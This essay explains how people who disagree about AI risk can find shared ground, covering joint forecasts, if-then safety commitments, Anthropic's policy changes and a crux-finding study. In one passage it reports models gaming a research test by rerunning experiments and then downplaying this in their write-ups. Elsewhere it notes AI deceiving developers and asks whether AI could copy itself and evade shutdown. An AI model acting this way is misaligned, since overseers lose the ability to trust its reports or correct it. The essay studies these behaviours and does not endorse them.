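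The group first agreed to define strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Each camp then granted the other a conditional claim.

The AI 2027 team agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They accepted that, until then, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. They also accepted that automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so research will speed up, but not dramatically. In their view, AI during this period will mostly serve as a tool that can't work alone for long, and industries will hand over tasks gradually. In return, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next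 decade, things will not be normal at all, and their framework will have failed or stopped being useful.

Both concessions came with reservations. The AI 2027 authors added in a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They think it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. They think their framework might remain helpful along the way if strong AGI came by that route.

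In the terms of the earlier formula, the two camps agreed to argue about P(C), the chance that the capability arrives by a given date. They agreed less about P(harm | C). Narayanan and Kapoor conceded little by accepting that strong AGI would not be normal. Such a system by definition picks up new tasks as readily as the best humans, so it could hardly spread through the economy as electricity did, and calling it "not normal" falls far short of calling it catastrophic. They conceded more in the essay's last point, where both camps agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. This is a conditional claim about harm with a fairly specific condition, and they accepted it while expecting outside bottlenecks to prevent such rapid improvement.

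The essay also contains a set of shared forecasts:

- Within a few years, AI will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. By 2027 or 2028 this could include every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- Even at the end of 2029, it would not greatly surprise any of the authors if AI could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.
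- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025. People will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.
- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores are a poor guide to real work, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller than they do.

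Both camps agreed that alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations, is unsolved. They concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build controls that work even if alignment fails. They opposed giving today's systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They wanted developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training. They also supported stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers and more technical expertise inside government, and thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy. The sample message about expert-beating systems contains a similar request, but it also calls for stopping a company that fails the tests, which the Asterisk essay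 does not propose.

### How the shared forecasts have fared

The forecast about new science has been the least accurate. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that in the year after the essay, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Together, this proof and the Navier–Stokes result refute the forecast for mathematics more than two years before its date.

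Someone could still defend the forecast by pointing out that a human took part in the Riemann proof, or that "science" means learning about the world through experiments. Both defences are possible because the essay defined neither "independently" nor "science", but they make the forecast much weaker than it sounded in 2025.

The claim that AI would not work alone for long also looks doubtful, at least for checkable tasks, where METR's tests now put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. So does the claim that AI research would not accelerate dramatically before strong AGI. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their own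 most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's range for the overall speed-up was wide, and people can disagree about whether 1.7 counts as dramatic, but it was well beyond what forecasters who expected faster progress had predicted.

Nobody can yet say whether strong AGI will arrive before 2029, but some of the people who signed the joint forecast that it probably won't have since moved away from that view. When the essay appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Each date was two to four years later than it had been when they published AI 2027, so the two camps compared their views at a time when the AI 2027 authors were unusually cautious. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts for automated programming about a year and a half earlier (*Q1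 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with the joint forecast.

Other parts have held up. AI still fails at mundane work, although the forecast about booking flights was so cautious that almost nothing could refute it. Evidence from software companies also supports the prediction of gradual change. Narayanan observed in September 2026 that AI now writes nearly all the code at many of them, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Consumers are adopting AI more quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use had more than doubled and that the price of a given level of performance was falling faster than for any earlier transformative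 technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor care about how fast organisations hand over important decisions, and heavy personal use doesn't measure that.

Forecasters who expected faster progress also have errors to admit. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70 to 90 percent. An advocate can truthfully say that the best-known alarming forecast was too fast at first, provided they add that actual progress has since moved closer to the predicted pace.

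### What skeptics have conceded

As a self-described "responsible" AI skeptic, Williams refuses to call today's systems fancy autocomplete, deny that they can do things they plainly do, or confidently predict that the methods behind them will soon stop producing progress. He also doesn't assume that human abilities depend on a mysterious mechanism that machines could never copy. He concedes that skeptics' forecasts have often been worse than those of the people they call crazy. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved that score in July 2025.

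Williams remains skeptical that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world almost at once. He distinguishes the direction of each development from its speed or scale, and he thinks the best skeptical arguments cast doubt only on speed and scale. At most, they show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and change more gradual than believers expect. Because none of these arguments is decisive, he says, collective decisions should give heavy weight to the possibility that the believers are right.

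That gives advocates most of what they seek from a conditional framing. But like a conditional with no date, it leaves the timing open. Someone who expects machines to overtake people in 2090 is also directionally correct, and can reasonably want to wait before writing many of the rules.

Narayanan's concessions are more specific. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that his framework is right "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. In an earlier passage that the Asterisk essay quotes, he and Kapoor wrote that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this was more likely if such self-improvement happened. In September, Narayanan noted that his team's study had found AI agents weak in creativity and judgment when they tried to do research, but he declined to rely on the finding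 because those limits might soon disappear. He based his case on human bottlenecks instead. He also argued that fully closed-loop self-improvement, with no human oversight along the way, could break human control, and that it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

An advocate who opens by granting Narayanan that AI agents lack creativity would therefore be conceding something he has already set aside.

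In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build superintelligent AI but concedes that the attempt can do damage. An advocate can discuss that damage with him without mentioning superintelligence. Other critics reject even the middle position. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) rejects the description of AI as normal.

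### Which limits are real in December 2026?

The best evidence of a limit that matters to the case for risk comes from a test of whether AI can do AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two leading models to invent a new training technique. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

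Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gains. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of them on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. After Owen and Bye allowed for that, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even this small gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but still fell short, which suggests that AI struggles both to think of research ideas and to carry them out.

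An advocate can therefore say that AI cannot yet do AI research on its own, while noting that the test covered only one invention and that companies have since released stronger models than the two tested without preparation. Owen and Bye also think recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

In the same test, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance made a useless method look good, and records of their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The behavior supports Wu's objection to Patel, since the models had a clear measure of success and gamed it. A skeptic can fairly cite it as evidence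 that AI is unreliable. An advocate can grant that and point out that a system that misreports its own work is also harder to supervise.

AI companies also have not achieved full autonomy. Narayanan noted that the highest level of automation stood at 0 percent in Anthropic's September chart of its research work, and quoted OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Patel's point about learning also holds. His example is that people master an unfamiliar video game much faster than current AI does.

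Several familiar concessions have meanwhile become false. The table pairs each with something an advocate can still grant.

| Familiar concession | Why it no longer holds | What an advocate can grant instead |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can't do serious mathematics" | AI solved Navier–Stokes and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | AI is weaker where answers need human judgment than where a computer can check them |
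| "AI only repeats what people already know" | It has found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities | In Owen and Bye's test, it could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one |
| "AI loses its way after a few minutes" | The best models complete about half of checkable tasks that take people a week | In OpenAI's and Google's own use, tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time are still minutes long |
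| "AI contributes little to building AI" | METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic | People still direct the research, and no company reports full autonomy |
| "Progress has stalled" | The length of task that models can complete is still doubling every few months | The clearest speed-ups are in programming and mathematics, and progress may slow later |

The entries in the last column will also go out of date, some perhaps within months. An advocate can prepare for that by naming the test and the month, as in "in October 2026 the best unaided attempt reached 15 percent". Before conceding a limit, they can also ask whether they would still make the same argument if the next model removed it.

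## Can people who disagree about AI's future agree on an if-then rule?

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that requires specific safeguards once an AI system shows a named capability. It turns a conditional framing into policy. Someone who expects the capability next year can support the rule in the hope of getting strong safeguards soon, and a capability skeptic can support it because they expect that nobody will ever have to implement those safeguards.

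Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, argued for them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He wrote that such a commitment could be "an appealing compromise" between people who think a dangerous capability could be imminent and people who think it may never come. He added that the doubters might expect the commitment to involve little more than running tests.

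### The trigger, the test, the safeguard and the enforcer

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes suggest that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might mean one above 10 percent.

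Testing for the capability is harder than describing it. The ideal experiment would ask amateurs to build a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group working without it, but nobody could do this safely. Researchers can instead have people attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute. They can also pair amateurs with a human expert playing a future AI, to learn where advice helps most. In 2024 most developers used the cheaper method of asking the model questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are much better at ruling the capability out than at confirming it, because a model that fails easy ones probably can't replace an expert, but a model that passes them may only have memorised similar material.

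Once a model has the capability, its developer must ensure that even a determined user can't get the dangerous advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or keep the model. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development when warning signs appeared.

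In 2024 the companies mostly enforced these commitments themselves. Karnofsky thought the framework would eventually need outside auditors and regulation, because no one should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large profits. He also proposed an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building more capable models. He thought the framework was a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, so it offers little to a skeptic who mainly worries about the damage AI already does.

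### What a skeptic pays if the capability never arrives

An if-then rule requires companies to spend some money before any model reaches the trigger, because safeguards take time to build. Karnofsky quoted Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready in time. A skeptic will see some of this spending as waste, but not all of it, because good security also keeps out ordinary thieves and rival companies.

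False alarms can cost much more. No test can show exactly when a model becomes dangerous, so Karnofsky suggested a buffer, with safeguards starting when the capability seems near. Suppose a rule costs $100 million in testing and preparation whatever happens, plus $10 billion in safeguards and delays if it is triggered, and that the test never misses the capability. The table applies these invented figures to the worried person and the two skeptics from the earlier discussion of conditional arguments.

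| Person | Chance that the capability arrives | Expected cost with no false alarms | Expected cost if the test gives a false alarm 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 80% | $8.1 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Skeptic | 10% | $1.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Firm skeptic | 0.1% | $0.11 billion | $1.11 billion |

If the test were perfect, the firm skeptic would expect to pay for little beyond the testing, as Karnofsky suggested. A 10 percent false-alarm rate makes the rule ten times as expensive for the skeptic but barely changes its cost for the worried person. The two will therefore disagree about how wide the buffer should be. The worried person wants a wide one because a late trigger could be disastrous, and the firm skeptic wants a narrow one because nearly every alarm they expect is false. The rule lets them put off arguing about whether the capability will arrive, but only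 until they have to decide how much evidence would show that it has. One possible compromise is to let the safeguards lapse if a better test later shows that the model lacks the capability.

### Who chooses the trigger, and when

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed giving this decision to government AI safety institutes. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, published in TIME in 2024, would commit the United States, China and other signatories to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once the institutes decided that AI was too close to escaping human control. The proposal was partly a response to skeptics such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who had compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The Observatory conceded that existing AI was far below the danger level and could continue unaffected, but argued that one breakthrough might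 bring AI to that level within months, so countries should agree on the rule beforehand.

One clause makes the treaty a bigger commitment for skeptics than it looks. Developers could go on building more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent (1 in 50,000) a year, which the proposal gave as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable data on losing control of AI, so a developer might be unable to prove that a harmless system was safe. A skeptic who agreed to stop development if AI became dangerous could therefore end up having to stop it unless AI was proven safe.

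The writer Michael Dickens proposes choosing triggers retroactively. He asks what if-then commitments people would have made in 2020, and suggests that they would have called for a pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. He argues that AI models have since done such things or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. He doesn't think it matters much whether a model has definitely crossed a line, because the time to restrict a system is when it looks potentially dangerous.

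Asking whether an AI behaviour would have alarmed people in 2020 is a useful check on whether they have since changed their standards. Someone who would have been alarmed then should be able to explain why they no longer are. As a basis for agreement, though, this test lacks the main attraction of an if-then rule, which is that both sides accept the trigger before they know whether a system will reach it. Skeptics did not agree to these triggers in 2020, and an advocate who lists them afterwards can leave out those that turned out to be harmless. For example, many people would once have named fluent conversation as the moment to worry, but chatbots reached that point without a catastrophe.

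### What companies did at their own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to apply their rules in 2025, and neither waited for proof. In May, Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4, saying it had not established whether the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons but could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. A firm skeptic could call both decisions false alarms, but they caused little disruption, since the companies still released the products with extra safeguards.

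The promise to stop proved much weaker. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's original policy required matching safeguards for each capability level and committed it to pausing if it could not provide them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that arrangement in February 2026. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, because it believed that keeping the commitment while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, argued for the change and said that the earlier strategy of specific commitments had been a mistake.

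He had warned in his 2024 paper that voluntary promises would not hold back competition, and in April 2025 OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Even so, the revision damaged the bargain. The worried side had accepted a promise of later action in place of immediate action, and the company that made the promise then withdrew it, at no loss to skeptics.

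Companies can also rewrite the trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may well improve a badly worded threshold, but the company that has to pay for the safeguards shouldn't be the only one deciding when to revise it.

A company can meet the research threshold with a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost. It can also meet it with a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses Anthropic's filings to investors to trace how the company decided it had met this threshold. On November 9, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold,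 though it called that judgment uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Forecasts are worth using because measurements can show that research has sped up only after it has happened. Anthropic admitted on November 2 that it had previously missed such an acceleration until afterwards. Whether the threshold had been crossed was also a very close call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reported that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2, and that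 most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

However, it is hard to persuade a skeptic to accept a trigger based on forecasts. The rule was meant to work without anyone having to accept a forecast, but Anthropic's own forecast triggered it. Outsiders can't check that forecast either, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's study.

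It was also unclear what should follow. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". It already had plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its safeguards harder. It recommended more demanding measures for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its policy on the pace of development was not due until January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). An important part of the response was therefore due two months after the condition was met.

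### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for laws that would bind every leading developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.

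The last of these is an if-then commitment that a government enforces. Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that under it, a qualified agency could block a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures. The government could stop a company from training such a model or releasing it. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He came to prefer thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Thresholds also suit a skeptic better, because a company whose models never reach one loses no computing power.

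The speed limit is a different kind of agreement because every advance at the frontier would trigger it, including harmless ones. A company that trained a more advanced model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Someone who thinks progress is about to stall should expect few such waits and can accept the rule with little disruption, but someone who expects AI to keep improving without becoming dangerous would face repeated delays.

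Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called this wholly inadequate. He supposed, for argument's sake, that only six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Anthropic's waits would then add at most 84 days, and Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days.

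The company also took more expensive steps. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those repairs are useful even if skeptics are right about everything else. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and on the same day as Amodei's essay it called for shared limits on capability that would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. Parekh noted that OpenAI's proposal gave governments no role and included no enforcement.

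David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation benefit the companies it covers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as arguing that the rules impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb, but would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. He had already told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He rejected the if-then rule despite being the kind of skeptic such a rule is supposed to win over.

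Critics who want regulation have a related complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow, and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, urged the government to regulate without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation drew accusations of regulatory capture. Anthropic's delays are some evidence that he is sincere, but his proposal could still favour the company even if he is.

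The strength of the objection depends on the measure. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, but a high capability threshold would not affect most small companies, because their models would fall far below it. If a small company did build a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its size would be a poor reason to exempt it. The greater danger is that the leading companies help write the threshold and the test, and choose versions that they can pass and newcomers can't. An agency that sets both in public, with advice from people who don't work for those companies, would reduce that danger. Public funding for the tests would answer much of Sacks's complaint about fixed costs, and would also reduce what a skeptic's business spends if the capability never arrives.

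## How do you find out what evidence would change a skeptic's mind?

An if-then rule works only if both sides agree on what would meet its condition. Two people arguing about AI need a similar agreement, but asking a skeptic directly "what would change your mind?" often gets an answer like "if it could really think", which nobody can check.

Smaller questions work better than asking the skeptic directly what would change their mind. The advocate can ask how likely the skeptic thinks an AI catastrophe is by some date, and then ask for something AI might do in the next few years that would surprise them. The skeptic then estimates how likely that event is, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened and if it didn't. If the last two estimates are the same, the event is not a crux, however impressive it would be, and the advocate can ask for another.

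It also helps to know what kind of claim the doubt rests on. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Observations bear on the factual and causal ones. But test results won't answer a skeptic whose premise is definitional, such as a definition of intelligence that excludes machines, or moral, such as the view that new medicines are worth a 1 percent risk.

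### How far one result should move someone

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the danger is real ÷ chance of the result if it isn't)

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999. They then see a result that is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, which raises their odds to 10 to 999, or about 1 percent. A worried person starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and sees a result that is half as likely if the danger is real. Their odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11 percent.

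The skeptic's estimate has risen tenfold, from 0.1 percent to only 1 percent. For a single result to move the skeptic from 0.1 percent to the worried person's original 20 percent, it would have to be about 250 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't, and few tests are that decisive. Three independent results, each ten times likelier if the danger is real, would move the skeptic from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. Looking for several cruxes is therefore more realistic than looking for one experiment that settles the argument.

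Both changes depend on the ratio. If a result is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their estimate. Likewise, a test result favours one person's view of AI over another's only if the two people gave that result different probabilities beforehand. The AI 2027 and "normal technology" camps found no sharp near-term disagreements at the workshop, so they had little to test.

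Bayes' rule also implies that people can't expect evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average. Suppose the skeptic gives the danger a 0.1 percent chance of being real, and their alarming result has a 20 percent chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. Since the skeptic is nearly sure that the danger isn't real, they give the result about a 2 percent chance overall. If it appears, their estimate of the danger rises to about 1 percent. If it doesn't, their estimate falls to about 0.08 percent. Weighted by their chances, those two estimates average 0.1 percent, where the skeptic began, because the large rise is much less likely than the small fall.

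That balance always holds, because today's estimate already includes everything the person expects to find out. Anyone who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried now. One skeptic caught this mistake in their own forecast during a 2023 study described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). After putting the risk at one in 100 million, they told another participant that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. "Then the obvious occurred to me," they wrote, and they raised the forecast tenfold. Later they raised it tenfold again, this time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

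People who are worried about AI can make the same mistake just as easily. An advocate who is certain that next year's models will be frightening has no reason to wait for those models.

### Why AI passes tests without settling anything

Milestones often disappoint even when they have precise wording, a deadline and a judge. The software engineer Steve Newman tried to explain why in *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023). He described a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes it, and everyone then sees how the program works and concludes that the test never required intelligence.

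Newman blamed the tests as much as the people. Many tests are proxies, chosen because they are easier to judge than the ability people care about. Chess was used as a test of reasoning, but a program can play it well by searching through moves. The bar exam was used as a test of legal ability, but GPT-4 passed it without the memory and reliability a lawyer needs. The exam works for humans because those who pass usually have these other abilities too, but a machine that passes may not.

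Programs can also meet a milestone by a fluke. A book by a program called Racter came out in 1984. Anyone whose milestone was "an AI publishes a book" would have had to concede then, although publishers were interested only because a computer had written it. Newman therefore wanted to exclude results that people value for their novelty, and to wait for several successes in different fields before drawing a conclusion.

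To avoid relying on proxies, he proposed testing AI on real work with economic value, but the work left for people changes as AI improves. Suppose the milestone is the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can complete. As AI improves, people use it to clear the easy requests, and only those it can't handle stay open, so the score stays near zero however good AI becomes. Job descriptions also shift toward work AI can't do. A colleague suggested measuring the share of completed requests that AI had handled. This avoids the problem but shows only what AI tools in general have already done, not what a new model can do.

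Newman thought only two of his proposals met every criterion. One was acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and the other was walking into an unfamiliar house and doing the laundry. The Putnam is no longer much use as a test, because AI has since solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. Newman had expected AI to climb the Putnam rankings before it produced new theorems, so AI has also passed the milestone he considered harder.

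A well-made test can still be a poor crux, because the criteria for a good test don't cover what either side would conclude from the result. For example, some skeptics think that an AI could not seize control of anything without capable robots, so a robot that could do laundry in unfamiliar houses should worry them a little more. The same robot would not worry a skeptic who thinks that AI will have no reason to harm anyone.

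### How 22 forecasters searched for cruxes

The most thorough search for cruxes about AI risk so far is a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg and colleagues. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify the evidence that would change each person's mind. Eleven participants were skeptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested many of them.

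All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median initial estimate was 0.10 percent among skeptics and 25 percent among concerned participants.

For eight weeks in April and May, the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, with one person from each side. On each call they summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Together with the organisers, they produced about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all meant to have an answer by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four into questions that took about an hour.

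For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the estimate for "no", since the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the participant's current one. For example, someone who currently puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, gives an event a 35 percent chance, and would move to 28 percent if it happened must move to 15.7 percent if it doesn't.

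They then gave each question a score called the value of information:

value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

D measures how far an answer would move the person's estimate. If *p* is the present estimate and *q* the new one, D is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). It uses logarithms because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often means more than a move from 15 to 18 percent. Weighting D by the answer's probability keeps unlikely scenarios from scoring high just because they would move the estimate a lot. Skeptics said that two AI disasters of increasing size would raise their estimate to 1.3 percent, but they gave those disasters about a one in 400 chance, so the question scored low.

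The raw scores are hard to interpret, so the organisers also compared each one with the score of a hypothetical question whose answer would reveal for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The question that would move the person from 20 percent to either 28 or 15.7 percent scores about 2 percent as high, roughly the same as the concerned group's best questions.

A second score, the value of discrimination, measured how much closer two people's views would be, on average, once they knew the answer to a question. It was negative for questions whose answers would push them further apart.

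### Which questions scored best

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, often a different person's answer, so the estimates in a row don't average out exactly.

| Question, to be answered by about 2030 | Skeptics' chance of yes | Skeptics' estimate of catastrophe if yes / if no | Concerned group's chance of yes | Concerned group's estimate if yes / if no |
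|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Will superforecasters put AI extinction risk at 5% or more? | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Will at least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates? | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Will top forecasters be 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
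| Will AI solve one of a set of famous open mathematical problems? | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| Will the US government require tests before AI systems are deployed? | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 80% | 21% / 21% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most from a shift among superforecasters, and the concerned group from a shift among safety researchers. People whose reasoning you trust are likely to have changed their minds for a reason that would convince you too, so this was probably not simple deference. But it doesn't help an advocate much, who still has to find out what would convince the superforecasters.

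After that, the lists differed. The skeptics' next-best questions were about lethal technology and an AI that influenced an election on its own initiative, while the concerned group cared more about war between major powers and progress in making AI safe. Several popular topics of public debate, including faster US economic growth, apps written entirely by AI and compulsory testing, scored zero for the median person in either group.

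The METR question did the most to bring the groups together. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would remove about 5 percent of the typical pair's disagreement.

In that pair, the skeptic, given the alias Blake, put the risk at 0.2 percent, and the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9 percent. If METR found the three abilities, Blake would move only to 0.22 percent while Yael would rise to 30.5, widening the gap from about 23 points to 30. If METR didn't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to 19 points. Both thought the second outcome was more likely, so they expected to end up about one point closer on average. The best crux in the study therefore works mainly by reassuring worried people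 if the abilities aren't found, not by converting skeptics.

Some pairs would do much better than the median. The same question removed 23 percent of the disagreement between one skeptic at 1.1 percent and one concerned participant at 30 percent. A group median is therefore a poor guide to any particular conversation.

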